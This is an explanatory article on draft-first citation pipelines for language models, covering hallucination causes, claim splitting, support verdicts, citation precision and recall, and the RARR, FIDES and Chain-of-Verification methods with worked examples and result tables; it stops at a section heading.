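# Drafting an answer first, then finding a source for each claim or flagging it

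## What the second pass does, step by step

In a draft-first pipeline, a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) writes an answer, and a second pass looks for a source for each statement in it. Depending on what the search finds, the second pass cites a source, corrects the statement, deletes it or marks it for the reader. Researchers also call this method post-hoc citation. It addresses a defect of language models, which mix well-founded and invented statements in the same fluent prose.

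### Why fluent answers contain unsupported statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces invented claims to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns which sequences of words are likely from a very large body of text. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns that recur millions of times, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a freshly pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

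The proof treats writing as a harder version of a yes/no question. Take an even mix of valid statements and plausible errors, and use the probability that the model assigns to each statement to sort one from the other. Then

error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining. Where sorting is no better than a coin toss, the bound comes close to 1.

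Later training ought to teach the model not to guess when it doesn't know, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point more, on average, than a blank. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites this account along with a more pessimistic result, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of such errors on every input. It also cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. Guesses are hard for a reader to spot because they tend to be as specific as facts, such as "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn".

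Newer models make fewer errors, but they still make some. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall and subtracts wrong answers from right ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which implies about 12 wrong answers in every 100 questions.

A citation doesn't prove that the source exists. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found no trace of the cited title in 55.4% of responses, and in 35.3% for the models released in 2026. But Stanford researchers reran prompts from older papers on twenty models and found that the newest almost never invent references, according to Vladimir Gubailovsky's Russian press report, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026). The two studies used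 different prompts, and the rate of invented references probably depends heavily on how obscure the requested literature is.

A real source may not support the claim it is cited for. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models from late 2025 on difficult questions about law, medicine, research and programming, and required citations. One response cited a real paper for the claim that SimpleQA, a set of test questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but SimpleQA's designers wanted answers that do not change over time. On the research questions, web search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of claims still had content that the source did not support. Finding these errors requires opening the source, which is slow. Two postgraduates needed around ten hours to extract and check just over 120 claims.

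### Three orders of work

Most systems that cite sources do so while writing. They build on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and places them in the model's prompt, so that the model can draw on them as well as on its training. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, point out that plain RAG produces no citations; the designer has to add them. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, used a prompt that lists numbered passages of 100 words each, then the question, and asks the model to put the number of the relevant passage after each statement. Models can still give wrong or even non-existent citation numbers, which Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, attribute to models' tendency to treat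 such markers as generic placeholders.

A model can also choose its sources before it writes. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the model copies relevant snippets word for word from the documents, groups them into one cluster per planned sentence, and writes each sentence from its cluster and the sentences before it. The snippets then serve as the citations. For long answers to questions, this cut the cited text from about 2,150 tokens (word pieces) per sentence to 65 or fewer, and an automatic check found far more sentences backed by their citations. On summaries of several documents, citing while writing scored better on the same check. People needed less than half the effort to verify the output.

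The draft-first method leaves sources until the end. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, stress that the second pass can use the complete draft, whereas a model that cites while writing must choose each citation based on the text so far and whatever evidence it already has. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) notes that the second pass also works on the output of any model, without access to its internals. However, the second pass takes extra computation, and a source found afterwards may agree with a sentence without having influenced it. Such a citation lacks what Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call citation faithfulness.

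Drafting first is less common in research than retrieving sources first. Of the methods in Schreieder and colleagues' survey that use outside documents, 58% retrieve them before writing and 18% afterwards. In most of the rest, the user supplies the documents.

### The pipeline at work on four claims

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the Eiffel Tower and the model drafts this (the answer and the search results below are invented for illustration):

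> The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and rises 350 metres above Paris. Workers have repainted it 19 times. It is the most beautiful structure in the city.

**Claim splitting.** The second pass first breaks the draft into statements that a checker can test one at a time. The draft's first sentence contains two claims, a date and a height, and a single verdict on the whole sentence would hide that one is right and the other is wrong. Each claim also needs rewording so that it makes sense alone. "Workers have repainted it 19 times" becomes "Workers have repainted the Eiffel Tower 19 times", because a search engine cannot identify what "it" refers to. To provide context for this rewording, the extractor in *VERISCORE* (2024) gives the model up to three sentences before the one being split and one after.

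Some sentences contain nothing to check. *VERISCORE* covers only claims that describe a single event or state, and excludes advice, fiction and subjective opinion. Claimify, the extraction method of *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), labels such a sentence "No verifiable claims" and drops it from the later steps. If a sentence mixes fact and opinion, Claimify keeps only the fact. The second pass therefore drops the opinion about the tower's beauty and carries three claims to the next step.

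For each remaining claim, a model writes a query, and a search engine or document index returns possible sources. If the draft's figure is wrong, a query that repeats it ("Eiffel Tower 350 metres") can return pages with the same mistake, so a query that leaves the figure out is safer.

| Claim | Query | Best evidence passage |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. | Eiffel Tower opening year | An encyclopedia entry that gives 1889 as the year of opening |
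| The Eiffel Tower is 350 metres tall. | Eiffel Tower height | A visitor guide that gives the height to the tip as 330 metres |
| Workers have repainted the Eiffel Tower 19 times. | Eiffel Tower number of repaintings | An article on how crews repaint the tower every few years, with no total |

Systems vary a good deal in how hard they search. The checker that Fan and colleagues built to grade models runs up to five rounds, collecting five candidate sources per search. In each round it opens up to two web pages and a PDF in full and keeps only the most relevant blocks of text, roughly 1,500 words. After each round, the checker uses a language model to assess whether the evidence is sufficient or the query needs refining.

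**Judging.** A passage on the right subject is not yet a passage that supports the claim. Gao and colleagues' simplest draft-first baseline skips this distinction: it finds the best-matching passage for each sentence and cites it, whatever the passage contains. On the repainting claim, it would cite the article that has no total. A fuller pipeline has a judge, usually another language model or a smaller one trained for the purpose, which compares claim and passage and assigns a verdict:

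- *Supported*: the claim follows from the passage. The opening date gets this verdict.
- *Contradicted*: claim and passage cannot both be right. The height gets this one, because both figures concern the whole tower. A passage with the height of the top viewing platform would have contradicted nothing.
- *No evidence found*: the search produced nothing that settles the claim either way, as with the repaintings.

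**Action.** The date receives a citation. The height can be corrected from the passage, which then becomes its source; RARR, an early system of this type, edits unsupported content in this way while trying to leave the rest of the draft alone. For the repaintings there is no figure to put in place of 19, so the designer must choose between deleting the claim and keeping it with a flag. Deletion spares the reader a possible error at the risk of losing a correct fact. A flag preserves the fact and hands the checking to the reader. With a flag, the answer becomes:

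> The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 (encyclopedia entry) and is 330 metres tall (visitor guide). Workers have repainted it 19 times (no source found). It is the most beautiful structure in Paris.

The last sentence stands without a mark of any kind. A reader could take that for approval, unless the system also labels opinions.

### "Supported" and "true", "no source" and "false"

A verdict describes the relation between a claim and a passage. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people judge support with a test from earlier work by Rashkin and colleagues. The judges decided whether an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to the cited pages, …" followed by the claim. A listener can agree with that sentence and still think the pages are mistaken. Wallat and colleagues make the same point about documents that contain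 false information, where a wrong answer can have a correct citation.

A common reason for the gap is that the source is out of date. Suppose engineers fit a new aerial to the tower and the search returns a page from the year before. The second pass would mark a draft with the old height as supported. It would mark a draft with the new height as contradicted and replace the correct figure with the outdated one. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and found that they sometimes presented outdated information as current (*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*).

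"No evidence found" is weaker still, since it depends on the search as much as on the claim. The count of repaintings may be on a page that the query missed, or in a book that isn't online. Fan and colleagues criticise checkers that read only the short extracts on a search engine's results page, because a true claim can fail when the decisive sentence is in a table or footnote further down the source. An ambiguous extract can also let a false claim through. Reading full texts reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. On the claims that the two postgraduates labelled, Fan and colleagues' checker matched the human consensus about content 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for an earlier checker limited to extracts. The two postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of the claims.

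Many published scores combine the two failures. Liu and colleagues use the label "no support" both for a page that contradicts the statement and for one that is unrelated to it. The automatic judge that Gao and colleagues used returns 1 if the passage entails the statement and 0 otherwise, so a passage that contradicts the statement gets the same score as one that doesn't address it. A low score on such a measure shows that support is missing, but not how many of the statements are false.

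### Citation precision and recall

Liu and colleagues define two measures of how well an answer cites its sources. *Citation recall* is the share of statements needing verification that are fully supported by their citations, and *citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision if the statement's citations fully support it together but none does alone.

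Take an answer with four factual sentences and five citations:

| Sentence | Citations | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B, each sufficient alone | Yes | 2 |
| 2 | C, which is irrelevant | No | 0 |
| 3 | D and E, each covering half | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | None | No | 0 |

Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 4/5, or 80%. A system that attached every page on the internet to every sentence would have high recall and very low precision. Liu and colleagues audited four commercial AI search engines in early 2023 and found average recall of 51.5% and precision of 74.5%. Responses that people rated as more helpful often had less accurate citations.

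Definitions of precision and recall vary across studies. Saxena and colleagues compare a system's citations with a reference list of correct ones. Precision is the share of the system's citations that are on the list, and recall is the share of the listed citations that the system retrieves. A system that cites a good source missing from the list loses points under this definition but not under Liu and colleagues'.

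Neither of Liu and colleagues' numbers measures whether the answer is useful. Gao and colleagues also score fluency and correctness, because they found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it. A draft-first pipeline could similarly raise its recall by deleting unsupported claims. The corrected Eiffel Tower answer has a recall of 2/3, counting only its checkable claims. Deleting the claim about the number of repaintings would raise that to 100%, even if 19 is the right number.

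## RARR, which searches for evidence after the draft and edits what disagrees

Much of the later work on draft-first pipelines builds on RARR (Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision), first released as a preprint in October 2022. In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2023) argue that language models have learned what an answer should cover and how to present it, but struggle to memorise individual facts. RARR therefore tries to keep a draft's structure and style while correcting its facts.

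Two earlier systems also searched for evidence and then revised. Thorne and Vlachos (2021), in *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*, trained a model, EFEC, to correct single claims. Its training data came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, in which human annotators had deliberately introduced the errors. Thorne and Vlachos warned that such errors may not resemble those in real documents. The other system was Google's chatbot LaMDA. In an example from *LaMDA* (Thoppilan and colleagues, 2022), the chatbot drafts a reply that praises how an artist's work changed through her life. In a research step, it then queries a search tool, finds nothing to support the remark, and replaces it with a different statement from a source. RARR's designers wanted an editor that could handle many kinds of text and would change as little as possible.

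### From questions to edits

RARR runs mainly on PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. Its designers wrote prompts containing a few worked examples of each step, and PaLM continues the pattern without having been trained for the task.

Suppose a draft says that the British children's sitcom *Millie Inbetween* premiered on CBBC on 24 February 2014. RARR first turns the draft into questions, such as when the show premiered and which channel broadcast it. It generates questions three times and pools the results, because one round may catch a point that another missed. The questions replace claim splitting, since each one checks a single aspect of the draft. In a manual inspection of 40 drafts, the questions covered every aspect of the text in more than 80% of cases.

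RARR sends each question to Google Search and divides each of the top five web pages into overlapping four-sentence passages. A smaller model scores every passage for relevance to the question, and RARR keeps only the highest-scoring one.

PaLM then checks whether the passage agrees with the draft. It reads both along with the question, writes down the answer each one implies, and judges whether the two answers match. For the sitcom, a fan site gives the premiere as 1 October 2014, so the check reports a disagreement about the date.

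When the evidence disagrees with the draft, PaLM first identifies the words that need changing and then rewrites the draft with the new date. Sometimes it rewrites far too much and produces text close to that of the web page. RARR therefore measures the edit distance, the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn the old text into the new. It discards any edit with a distance over 50 characters or over half the length of the original text. The preprint, *Attributed Text Generation via Post-hoc Research and Revision* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022), gives only the half-length limit. RARR then moves to the next question, using the edited draft.

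Finally, RARR compiles an evidence report of at most five passages. It tries every possible selection *A* and keeps the one with the highest coverage:

Cover(*A*) = sum over all questions *q* of the highest relevance score that any passage in *A* has for *q*

The scores below are invented, and the limit is two passages instead of five.

| Passage | When did it premiere? | Which channel? | Who produced it? |
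|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Passages A and B together score 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.0. A and C score 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.3, the highest of the three pairs, so RARR would report A and C. Passage C has little relevance to the first two questions, but it is the only good source on the producer. The formula measures relevance to the questions, which is only a proxy for whether the passages support the text.

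RARR has no separate verdict for claims without evidence. If the search returns nothing useful, RARR finds no disagreement and leaves the claim in the answer unmarked. In the Eiffel Tower example, the claim about 19 repaintings would stay. Gao, Dai and colleagues list this as a limitation, because some of the claims RARR keeps are made up and should be removed. They recommend that any system built on RARR show readers which parts of the text lack support.

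### Attribution and preservation

Gao, Dai and colleagues score an edited answer on two measures. The first, *attribution*, is the percentage of the answer's sentences that the evidence report fully supports, so a sentence with even one unsupported detail scores zero. Human raters judge each sentence with the "According to…" test that Liu and colleagues also used.

*Preservation* measures how much of the original survives, and has two parts. Raters judge whether the edited text keeps the intent of the draft completely (1) or not (0). A program then computes textual similarity from the edit distance:

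similarity = max(1 − edit distance / length of the draft, 0)

The preservation score is the intent score multiplied by the character similarity, so an edit that changes the intent scores zero however few characters it alters. One 131-character draft in the tests wrongly said that an Indian pay commission had submitted its report in 2016. RARR changed the year to 2015, an edit distance of 1, so the similarity is 1 − 1/131, or about 99%.

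Raters judging intent ignore differences in factual detail. Their instructions give an example of a "very similar" pair: two descriptions of how Britain funds its health service, one with a budget of £176.5 billion and the other with £118 billion. Without this rule, every correction would count as damage, but the rule also means that replacing a correct figure with a wrong one barely lowers the preservation score.

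Attribution alone would be easy to game. As with citation scores, an editor could simply put a retrieved web page in place of the answer, since the page supports itself. Preservation would then fall to about zero. The opposite trick, leaving every draft untouched, gives perfect preservation and no gain in attribution. Gao, Dai and colleagues combine the two measures in their harmonic mean:

2 × attribution × preservation / (attribution + preservation)

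The harmonic mean is low if either number is low. The web-page trick, with 100% attribution and 1% preservation, would score about 2%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50.5%.

### Results against EFEC and LaMDA

The main experiment used 150 test passages in each of three tasks. PaLM wrote long-form answers to factual questions that people had typed into Google, and chains of reasoning for yes/no questions that need several steps. LaMDA wrote replies in conversations about factual topics. RARR, EFEC and LaMDA's research step then revised the same passages. EFEC received the evidence that RARR had found, so that the comparison tested the editing, not the search. LaMDA searched for its own evidence, and raters judged its output against that evidence, which is why its starting figures differ.

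| Task | System | Attribution before → after (%) | Intent preserved (%) | Preservation score (%) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | EFEC | 35.4 → 48.3 | 16.0 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| | LaMDA | 18.3 → 30.4 | 26.0 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| | RARR | 35.4 → 43.4 | 90.0 | 83.1 | 57.0 |
| Reasoning chains | EFEC | 24.5 → 51.7 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| | LaMDA | 15.8 → 27.0 | 40.0 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
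| | RARR | 24.5 → 31.5 | 92.6 | 84.6 | 45.9 |
| Conversations | EFEC | 13.2 → 48.7 | 39.7 | 23.7 | 31.9 |
| | LaMDA | 16.0 → 27.1 | 21.3 | 12.0 | 16.6 |
| | RARR | 13.2 → 28.3 | 95.6 | 78.1 | 41.5 |

EFEC raised attribution most in every task, but largely by cutting text. It reduced the two sentences about the pay commission to one, which said only that the commission dated from 2014. The evidence supported that sentence, but it left out the chairman and the report. EFEC was trained on single sentences, and Gao, Dai and colleagues expect that training on longer passages would help it a lot. LaMDA tended to write something new in a chattier style. According to the preprint, this is because the people who wrote its training examples had to rewrite statements that needed a source, with no emphasis on keeping the original wording. Neither system was built for the test that RARR's designers set,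 so the table is better evidence of a trade-off between attribution and preserving the original text than of RARR's superiority.

The harmonic mean also makes RARR look somewhat better than it is. An editor that changed nothing would score 100% on preservation, and with RARR's evidence its harmonic mean would be 52.3 for factual answers, 39.4 for reasoning chains and 23.3 for conversations. RARR improves on those figures by 4.7, 6.5 and 18.2 points. The gain is large only in conversations, where the drafts had the least support before editing.

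Even after editing, more than half of the sentences in every task lacked full support. Some, such as "I agree", need none, but better editing was clearly possible. Gao, Dai and colleagues revised 30 of the factual answers by hand until the evidence supported everything, and still scored 88% on preservation, which gives a harmonic mean of 93.6 with attribution. They suspect that much of RARR's shortfall comes from the search. RARR did well on distinct people, films and events, and badly on generalities such as "Video games require electricity", which few web pages state.

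The search can also bring up the wrong John Doe when a question asks where a certain John Doe lives. Many of the machine-written summaries of news articles concerned little-known people, and RARR's automatic attribution score on the summaries fell slightly, from 18.3% to 16.9%. PaLM's long answers to questions from online forums often contained opinions instead of specific facts, and attribution hardly changed.

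### How the wording of a query affects the evidence

RARR's designers also tested searching for the draft's own sentences instead of questions about them. On the factual answers, the two methods scored almost the same on an automatic version of the harmonic mean, 68.1 for questions and 67.8 for sentences. But PaLM's answers often read like Wikipedia, so its sentences closely matched text on the web. When the designers removed Wikipedia from the search results, the score fell to 64.3 for questions and 60.3 for sentences.

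The second difference, which the scores don't show, is that searching for a draft's own sentence can return pages that repeat its claim. One draft said that Georgia is known as the Peach State but that California produces the most peaches. A search for that sentence returned an article repeating the claim about California, which Gao, Dai and colleagues describe as confirmation bias. RARR's question, "Which state produces the most peaches?", returned a newer article that ranked South Carolina first. Searching for "Eiffel Tower 350 metres" would likewise risk finding pages that repeat that figure.

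The scoring favors the biased search. If the first page found agrees with the draft, attribution is high and preservation is perfect because no edit is needed. The neutral question forces an edit, which lowers the score. Gao, Dai and colleagues use the peaches as an example but don't count how often the wording of a query changes the verdict.

The paper does not mention that, in this example, the newer article was probably wrong and the draft right, since US crop statistics have long put California far ahead of South Carolina. A neutral question can turn up evidence that disagrees with the draft, but RARR has no step for deciding which is right. It keeps one passage per question and edits the draft to match wherever the two disagree.

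### Two bad edits

One draft correctly stated that the American police drama *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. The search returned a page where MeTV, a channel that shows old programmes, invited people to watch the series. RARR replaced NBC with MeTV but kept the dates, so the answer now gave the wrong channel for the original run.

All three safeguards failed. The page was relevant to a question about the show's channel. The agreement check compared "NBC" with "MeTV" and found two different answers, although both can be true at different times. The edit changed only four characters, far below the limit. A size limit catches excessive rewriting, but most factual errors are small, including those an editor introduces as well as those it removes.

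The agreement check prevents some such mistakes. When the designers switched it off, RARR had to edit the draft to fit every passage it found. One draft included the claim that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The search found a page on how ships' ballast water spreads invasive species in general, and RARR changed "ocean currents" to "ballast water", although the page did not support that claim.

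The other failure concerns reasoning. Asked whether Homer Simpson needs the fingers of both hands to count to five, the model had answered that he has five fingers and so needs only one hand. RARR found an article stating that characters in *The Simpsons* have four fingers, and it corrected the first sentence but left the conclusion unchanged. The edited answer said that Homer has four fingers and can count to five on one hand.

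This happens because RARR compares the draft with one passage at a time, on one question at a time, and the article contained nothing about counting to five. RARR never checks whether the draft's conclusions still follow from its premises after editing. Here, editing raised the attribution score of an answer that was wrong but coherent, and made it contradict itself.

Gao, Dai and colleagues checked whether the edited texts still led to the right answers. On the factual questions, RARR's edits improved the accuracy of the short answer that PaLM extracted from each text by roughly 5%. On the reasoning questions, all three editors reduced accuracy, by up to 2.6%.

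### Searching for facts instead of questions

The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) contrasts RARR with simpler systems that only attach citations. It also covers later methods in which a language model judges whether the evidence supports each segment of an answer. The most direct successor to RARR, from Yan, Chen and colleagues' *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025), changes the search. The paper argues that RARR's questions can miss facts in the draft or ask about things not in it. For a draft on why Mount Rainier is a dangerous volcano, one generated question was about the mountain's height, which the draft did not mention.

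The FIDES system splits the draft into sentences and replaces pronouns with names. It then divides each sentence into separate facts and uses each fact as a search query. Closely following RARR, it retrieves five web pages per query, splits them into four-sentence passages and keeps the best one. A language model compares that passage with the fact, and FIDES makes an edit if the two conflict. In the Mount Rainier draft, it changed the mountain's location from Oregon to Washington state. Finally, it groups the evidence by sentence, because a sentence with two facts may need two sources.

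Yan and colleagues tested FIDES on 150 questions from each of six datasets, with four language models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. They used RARR's automatic attribution score and added *evidence precision*, which is similar to citation precision and measures the share of the retrieved text that supports at least one sentence of the answer. The harmonic mean of these two scores was on average 0.13 to 0.19 higher for FIDES than for RARR, on a scale from 0 to 1.

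The two systems differ in several ways, so a second experiment is more informative. Yan and colleagues kept the rest of FIDES and changed only what it searches for, with GPT-3.5-turbo as the language model:

| Dataset | Separate facts | Generated questions | Whole sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 0.829 | 0.756 | 0.780 |
| Mintaka | 0.752 | 0.660 | 0.641 |
| Natural Questions | 0.714 | 0.602 | 0.620 |
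| StrategyQA | 0.527 | 0.448 | 0.391 |
| HotpotQA | 0.645 | 0.441 | 0.466 |

Facts performed best on all five datasets, while questions and whole sentences were close. The benefit seems to come from breaking the answer into small, complete pieces, which has its own difficulties (see the section on SAFE).

A fact is the kind of query that RARR's designers warned against, and these scores cannot settle the worry about confirmation bias because pages that repeat a false claim would raise both attribution and evidence precision. With GPT-3.5-turbo on Natural Questions, editing raised RARR's attribution from 0.508 to 0.556, but FIDES's only from 0.665 to 0.681. The smaller gain could reflect confirmation bias, since FIDES may have found pages that agreed with the draft and so had less to correct. It may also have found better evidence for claims that were true. The correction of Mount Rainier's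 location shows that a query containing an error can still retrieve the right answer.

The editing was still weak. Yan and colleagues report "abnormal" editing, apparently cases in which a score fell after the edit, at rates from 20% with Llama 3 70B to 43.75% with GPT-3.5-turbo. Their harmonic mean also leaves out preservation, or how much of the original answer survived.

### How often editing helps and harms

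By 2026 RARR was a standard point of reference. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, uses the comparison with EFEC to argue that tests of revision should report both the newly supported claims and whether the sound parts of the original survived. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes RARR as especially useful for commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain, but criticises correction systems that rely on a single search channel. Switching from Google to Bing changed RARR's scores by less than 1%, so the choice of general search engine may matter little, though that test does not cover material that both engines miss.

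Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also found a trade-off between support and preservation. They tested 916 document-based answers that a detector had flagged as containing unsupported content. A language model checked each claim against the document, and the system then deleted the failed claims, replaced them with text from the document, or rewrote them. Deletion kept 64.3% of the text and rewriting kept 80.1%. Three language models, one of which had also done the checking, then judged whether unsupported content remained. Deletion ranked first with all three judges, but the size of the improvement varied. Under the judge with the largest estimates, deletion cut the share of faulty answers by 39 percentage points and rewriting by 28. Under the judge with the smallest, the reductions were 4 and 1.5 points.

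The checker rejected far too many claims. Only 40% of those it rejected overlapped with passages that human annotators had marked as unsupported. The system also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers in the sample in which the annotators had found nothing unsupported. Text counted as preserved was not always useful. In one restaurant description, the system replaced a claim about the ambience with a sentence about the menu from the document, and the measure counted this as retained content.

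RARR edited more sparingly. It left unchanged 90% of the factual answers whose automatic attribution score was already above 0.9. That figure covers only drafts for which it had found supporting evidence, but a correct draft is most at risk when the search returns something misleading.

*Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) measured that risk on 25,870 short-answer questions. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered from memory, received five retrieved passages, and then revised its answer. Depending on the search method, revision turned 9.3% to 13.4% of all drafts from wrong to right, and 3.1% to 3.3% from right to wrong. Since 47% of the drafts were right to begin with, the model changed about one in fifteen correct answers to a wrong one. When asked for the second wife of Henry VIII, it first answered Anne Boleyn. The top passage confirmed this but also mentioned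 later wives, and the model switched to Anne of Cleves.

Reordering the search results produced more repairs than the other methods and about as many harmful changes. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues then trained a model to predict, before each revision, whether it would help. This raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.3 points over revising every draft, but the system still made 38% to 46% of the harmful revisions. It did about two points better when it could choose between the draft and a new answer written from the passages without using the draft.

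## Chain-of-Verification, where the model checks its draft without any source

RARR gives a model both a second look at its draft and new evidence from the web, so its results cannot show how much each contributes. Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) does not use the web. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) developed the method at Meta and describe it in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. One language model writes the draft, writes questions about it, answers them from memory and revises the draft. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a 2025 benchmark of self-correction, classifies CoVe as correction from internal knowledge and RARR as correction from external sources.

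### The four steps on a list of politicians

The paper's main example is a question that ChatGPT got wrong in 2023.

1. **Draft.** Asked for politicians born in New York, the model lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Michael Bloomberg and others.
2. **Plan.** The model reads the draft and writes questions that would test it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. **Answer.** It answers each question: Clinton in Chicago, Trump in Queens, Bloomberg in Boston.
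4. **Revise.** It reads the draft again along with the questions and answers, and writes a new list. Clinton and Bloomberg drop out, and Trump stays.

When CoVe revises biographies, the prompt introduces the model's answers with the words "From another source", and the model must write a text that agrees with both the draft and the answers. The same model wrote both, so there is no other source.

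### What the model sees while it answers

The variants of CoVe differ mainly in the third step.

| Variant | How the model answers the questions | Draft in view? | Other answers in view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | In the same prompt that plans them | Yes | Yes |
| Two-step | All together, in a second prompt | No | Yes |
| Factored | Each in its own prompt | No | No |
| Factor and revise | As in factored, then a further prompt compares each answer with the draft | No, until the comparison | No |

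Language models tend to repeat what is already in their prompt. If the draft lists Bloomberg among politicians born in New York, a model that can see the draft is more likely to repeat New York when asked where he was born. When the draft is hidden, the model sees only the question. The factored variant also stops one wrong answer from influencing the next. It needs many more prompts, but they can run in parallel.

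The comparison step in factor and revise labels each claim consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent. It can mislabel a claim even when every answer is right. In the paper's illustration, a draft mentions the 1845 US annexation of Texas, and the model answers that Texas seceded from Mexico in 1836. Dhuliawala and colleagues say the comparison should detect an inconsistency, but both dates are correct because they belong to different events. RARR made the same kind of mistake when it replaced NBC with MeTV.

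### Gains and losses in the 2023 experiments

The experiments used Llama 65B, a Meta model from early 2023 that is far weaker than current ones. There were four tasks:

- 56 questions asking for people of a given profession born in a given city
- 55 questions asking for members of a Wikipedia category, such as Mexican animated horror films
- 418 short factual questions with several answers each
- biographies

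Precision here is the share of listed items that are correct, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. FActScore is the percentage of a biography's atomic facts that an automatic checker finds supported in Wikipedia.

| Task and measure | Draft | Joint | Two-step | Factored | Factor and revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professions: precision | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Professions: correct names per list | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.38 | – |
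| Professions: wrong names per list | 2.95 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.79 | – |
| Categories: precision | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 | – |
| Categories: correct items per list | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.52 | – |
| Short questions: F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | – | 0.48 | – |
| Biographies: FActScore | 55.9 | 60.8 | – | 63.7 | 71.4 |
| Biographies: facts per text | 16.6 | 12.8 | – | 11.7 | 12.3 |

Every variant that hid the draft scored higher than the joint one. On the profession lists, the two-step variant removed 77% of the wrong names but also 36% of the correct ones, a loss that Dhuliawala and colleagues call relatively small. On the short questions, recall rose from 0.38 to 0.46, so revision can also add correct answers that the draft lacked.

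For the biographies, multiplying the score by the number of facts gives a rough count of supported facts per text. Factor and revise cut unsupported facts from about 7.3 to 3.5 per text, while supported facts fell only from 9.3 to 8.8. The plain factored variant kept about 7.5 supported facts, so the explicit comparison in factor and revise preserved correct facts as well as removing errors.

The paper also compares these scores with that of PerplexityAI, a commercial system that searches the web. PerplexityAI scored 61.6, well below CoVe's best, but its biographies were much longer, with about 25 supported facts each. It also did better on the rarest facts, which a model is least likely to have memorised.

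### Why a second look can help at all

CoVe adds no information, so any gain must come from knowledge that the model failed to use in the draft. When Llama listed people in a given profession who were born in a given city, only about 17% of the names were correct, yet it answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly. Part of the gap may come from the direction of the question, since biographies routinely give a person's birthplace but few texts list everyone born in a city.

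Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a more general reason. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and the models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. Recognition also lasted longer once training moved on to other material. GPT 5.4, a commercial model, could recall only 50% of a sample of basketball scores from around 2013, but it accepted 80% of the correct scores it was shown and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. The advantage of recognition over recall shrinks when the training text barely covers a fact, because the model can do neither, and when coverage is very good, because it can do both.

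Factored CoVe also had higher precision on the category lists with open questions (0.22) than with yes/no questions (0.19). ChatGPT correctly gave the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida's birthday as 29 July 1957 when asked for the date, but answered yes when asked whether it was 27 July. A yes/no question repeats the draft's claim, much as a search for the draft's own sentence does in RARR.

Facts that change over time are another reason to ask open questions. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models gave only the new version when asked an open question, but accepted both the old and new versions when asked yes/no questions.

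### Tests of hiding the draft since 2023

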